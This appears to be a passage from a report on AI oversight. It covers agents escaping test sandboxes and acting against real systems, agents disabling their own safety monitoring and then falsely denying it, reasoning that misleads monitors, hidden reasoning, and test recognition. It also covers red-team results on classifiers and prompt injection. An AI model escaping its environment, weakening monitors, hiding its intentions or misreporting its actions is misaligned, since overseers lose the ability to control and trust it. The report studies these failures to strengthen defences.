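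The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. Two of the affected organisations hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic told them, and the company was still trying to reach the third. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million of these, and Claude read them. According to Anthropic, the search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Those incidents involved seven runs, or about one run for every 1.3 million transcripts Claude read.

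Anthropic also replayed the first three incidents through checks that it uses elsewhere:

| Model | Share of actions auto mode would have blocked | Result from the monitor that reads transcripts afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions, so it would probably have missed the incident |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
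| An internal research model | 7% | Caught it, but probably only because the model wrote that it had done harm |

The most instructive result concerns Mythos 5, which kept writing that its surroundings were simulated despite good evidence that they were real. This led the monitor to treat the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and gave the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, the share of flagged actions rose from 1 per cent to about 50 per cent. This supports the decision to withhold the agent's explanations from auto mode's classifier.

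The same reasoning had influenced the human investigators. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that judgement and said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote. It now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and to recklessness in pursuing a task.

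Checks that read only actions can miss problems. Auto mode would have done little about the internal research model, perhaps because the model's actions looked like an ordinary cybersecurity exercise. The transcript monitor also found nothing wrong in those actions and depended on the model's admission, so it had to read this model's reasoning even though it needed to ignore another model's.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. A new classifier blocks attempts to escape a test environment before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person. It reliably catches the behaviour in the incidents, though Anthropic built it with those incidents in mind. The company also asks its partners to verify that the environment is isolated before each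 test, confirm that every task is solvable, and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims that may be false.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access for a cybersecurity test, and in a few runs they acted against real people and systems beyond the task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest tests and resumed most of the work around the start of October, after adding real-time monitoring and stricter limits on internet access.

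### Agents that weaken their own monitoring

On 20 October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. According to the ABC News article *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, the company thought the cause might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

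A monitor that the agent can change fails the first of Anderson's requirements, that the mechanism be tamper-proof. Even an agent that isn't hostile might change it. If the agent has permission to maintain the company's software, including the monitor, it might do so when told to fix whatever is slowing the system down. Auto mode's classifier has rules against disabling logs or editing the agent's own permissions, but the protection then depends on a classifier with a known miss rate. A company can get a firmer guarantee by denying the agent any access to the monitor.

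*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, published on LessWrong, evaluated 8,600 transcripts of real work for misconduct in which agents exaggerated success or weakened monitoring or review. Using real work avoids the question of how an agent behaves when it suspects a test, but the AI judges that read the transcripts also make errors.

### Less for a monitor to read

UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how far people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) draws on 25 expert interviews to assess how monitorability is likely to change. In December 2026 the institute followed up with results from its tests of new models in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, where Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude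 that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

One of these properties is that models have to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. A Chinese press report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the institute's figures. Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier result. Recent models are also better at leaving a chosen topic out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The institute has no data on how often this happens in ordinary use.

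In simulated tests where a monitor read only the models' actions, recent models also got past it more often than earlier models had. But the monitor caught nearly all attempts that needed the most complicated actions. The institute therefore still considers monitoring useful, but it found no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

As models need to write less of their reasoning, a monitor that reads the chain of thought loses information that no improvement to the monitor can restore, while a rule that limits email to approved addresses still works as well as before. Anthropic regards action checks and reasoning monitors as complementary, because a model that hides its intentions may still break a rule, and a model whose actions look harmless may reveal its intentions in writing. If written reasoning becomes less informative, assurance will depend more on action checks.

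### Models that recognise a test

Companies also rely on pre-release tests, which provide weaker evidence if the model can detect that it is being tested. In one such test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

Suppose a company runs 1,000 tests and finds no bad behaviour. If the tests represent real use, it can be 95 per cent confident that the model misbehaves in fewer than about 0.3 per cent of such cases. But if the model identifies 960 of the runs as possible tests, it might behave better in them for that reason. Only the other 40 runs then show how it behaves when it doesn't identify a possible test, and from those the company can be equally confident only that the misbehaviour rate is below about 7 per cent. This calculation is pessimistic, because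 a model can identify a possible test without changing its behaviour.

Models can also behave worse when they recognise that they are in a simulation. Anthropic ran 150 simulations of its cybersecurity incidents and recorded severely harmful actions in 82 per cent of runs with Claude Mythos 5, 31 per cent with Opus 5 and 33 per cent with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so these rates might overstate the danger in real use. But the company can't dismiss the results, because Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that its environment was simulated during the real incident.

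A monitor's measured error rates have the same weakness. To measure a miss rate, testers need examples of the model misbehaving. If the model behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test, they get few examples, all from cases where it was least likely to detect the test or adjust its behavior. Testers can add synthetic attacks, but these are based on guesses about how the model would misbehave.

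A gate that applies a fixed rule to every action is much less exposed to actions that pre-release tests missed. Auto mode and auto-review share part of this advantage because they also run in real use, where they can block such actions. Anthropic's pre-release tests, for instance, did not reveal that Mythos 5 would behave as it did.

### What outsiders have tested

Besides the miss rate, a developer that relies on monitors has to show that the actions that matter reach the monitor, that the miss rate still holds when an agent or attacker adapts, and that someone acts on the alarms. Outside evidence exists for some of these points.

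Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models, spent two weeks adding synthetic attacks to records of real coding work and checking whether auto mode would block them. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, and Apollo then tested the improved version on other attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. In this second set, it caught about half of the attacks the original had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the original had caught. This is good evidence that the improvement wasn't limited to the attacks Apollo had shared. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Apollo's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the exercise as a pilot, meant to develop the method.

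Anthropic also commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test prompt injections. In 720 attempts, none succeeded against the company's latest models with auto mode on. But only 0.09 per cent succeeded when the same models ran with no permission checks, so the result is weak evidence of auto mode's effect. The comparison for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is more informative, because that model was easier to attack. Auto-review reduced the success rate from 19.03 to 5.83 per cent, so nearly a third of the attacks that would have worked still did. OpenAI released a new version of auto-review shortly afterwards, which Trajectory Labs had not tested.

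Trębacz and colleagues don't expect such a system to provide firm guarantees. They warn that it isn't designed to stop a model that deliberately hides its aims, since the model could make a harmless-looking request or do its damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions. They recommend other kinds of monitoring for that risk. A low miss rate on requests to leave the sandbox is not evidence about actions inside it.

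Outsiders have less evidence about how companies respond to alarms, the step at which OpenAI's safeguards failed in June. METR had access to more than a thousand transcripts of the Hugging Face attack, but its investigation did not cover OpenAI's response or planned fixes. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate and interview its staff, who may share confidential information. For now, the evidence that OpenAI's staff would pause a suspicious test within 30 minutes is the company's own description of the rule.
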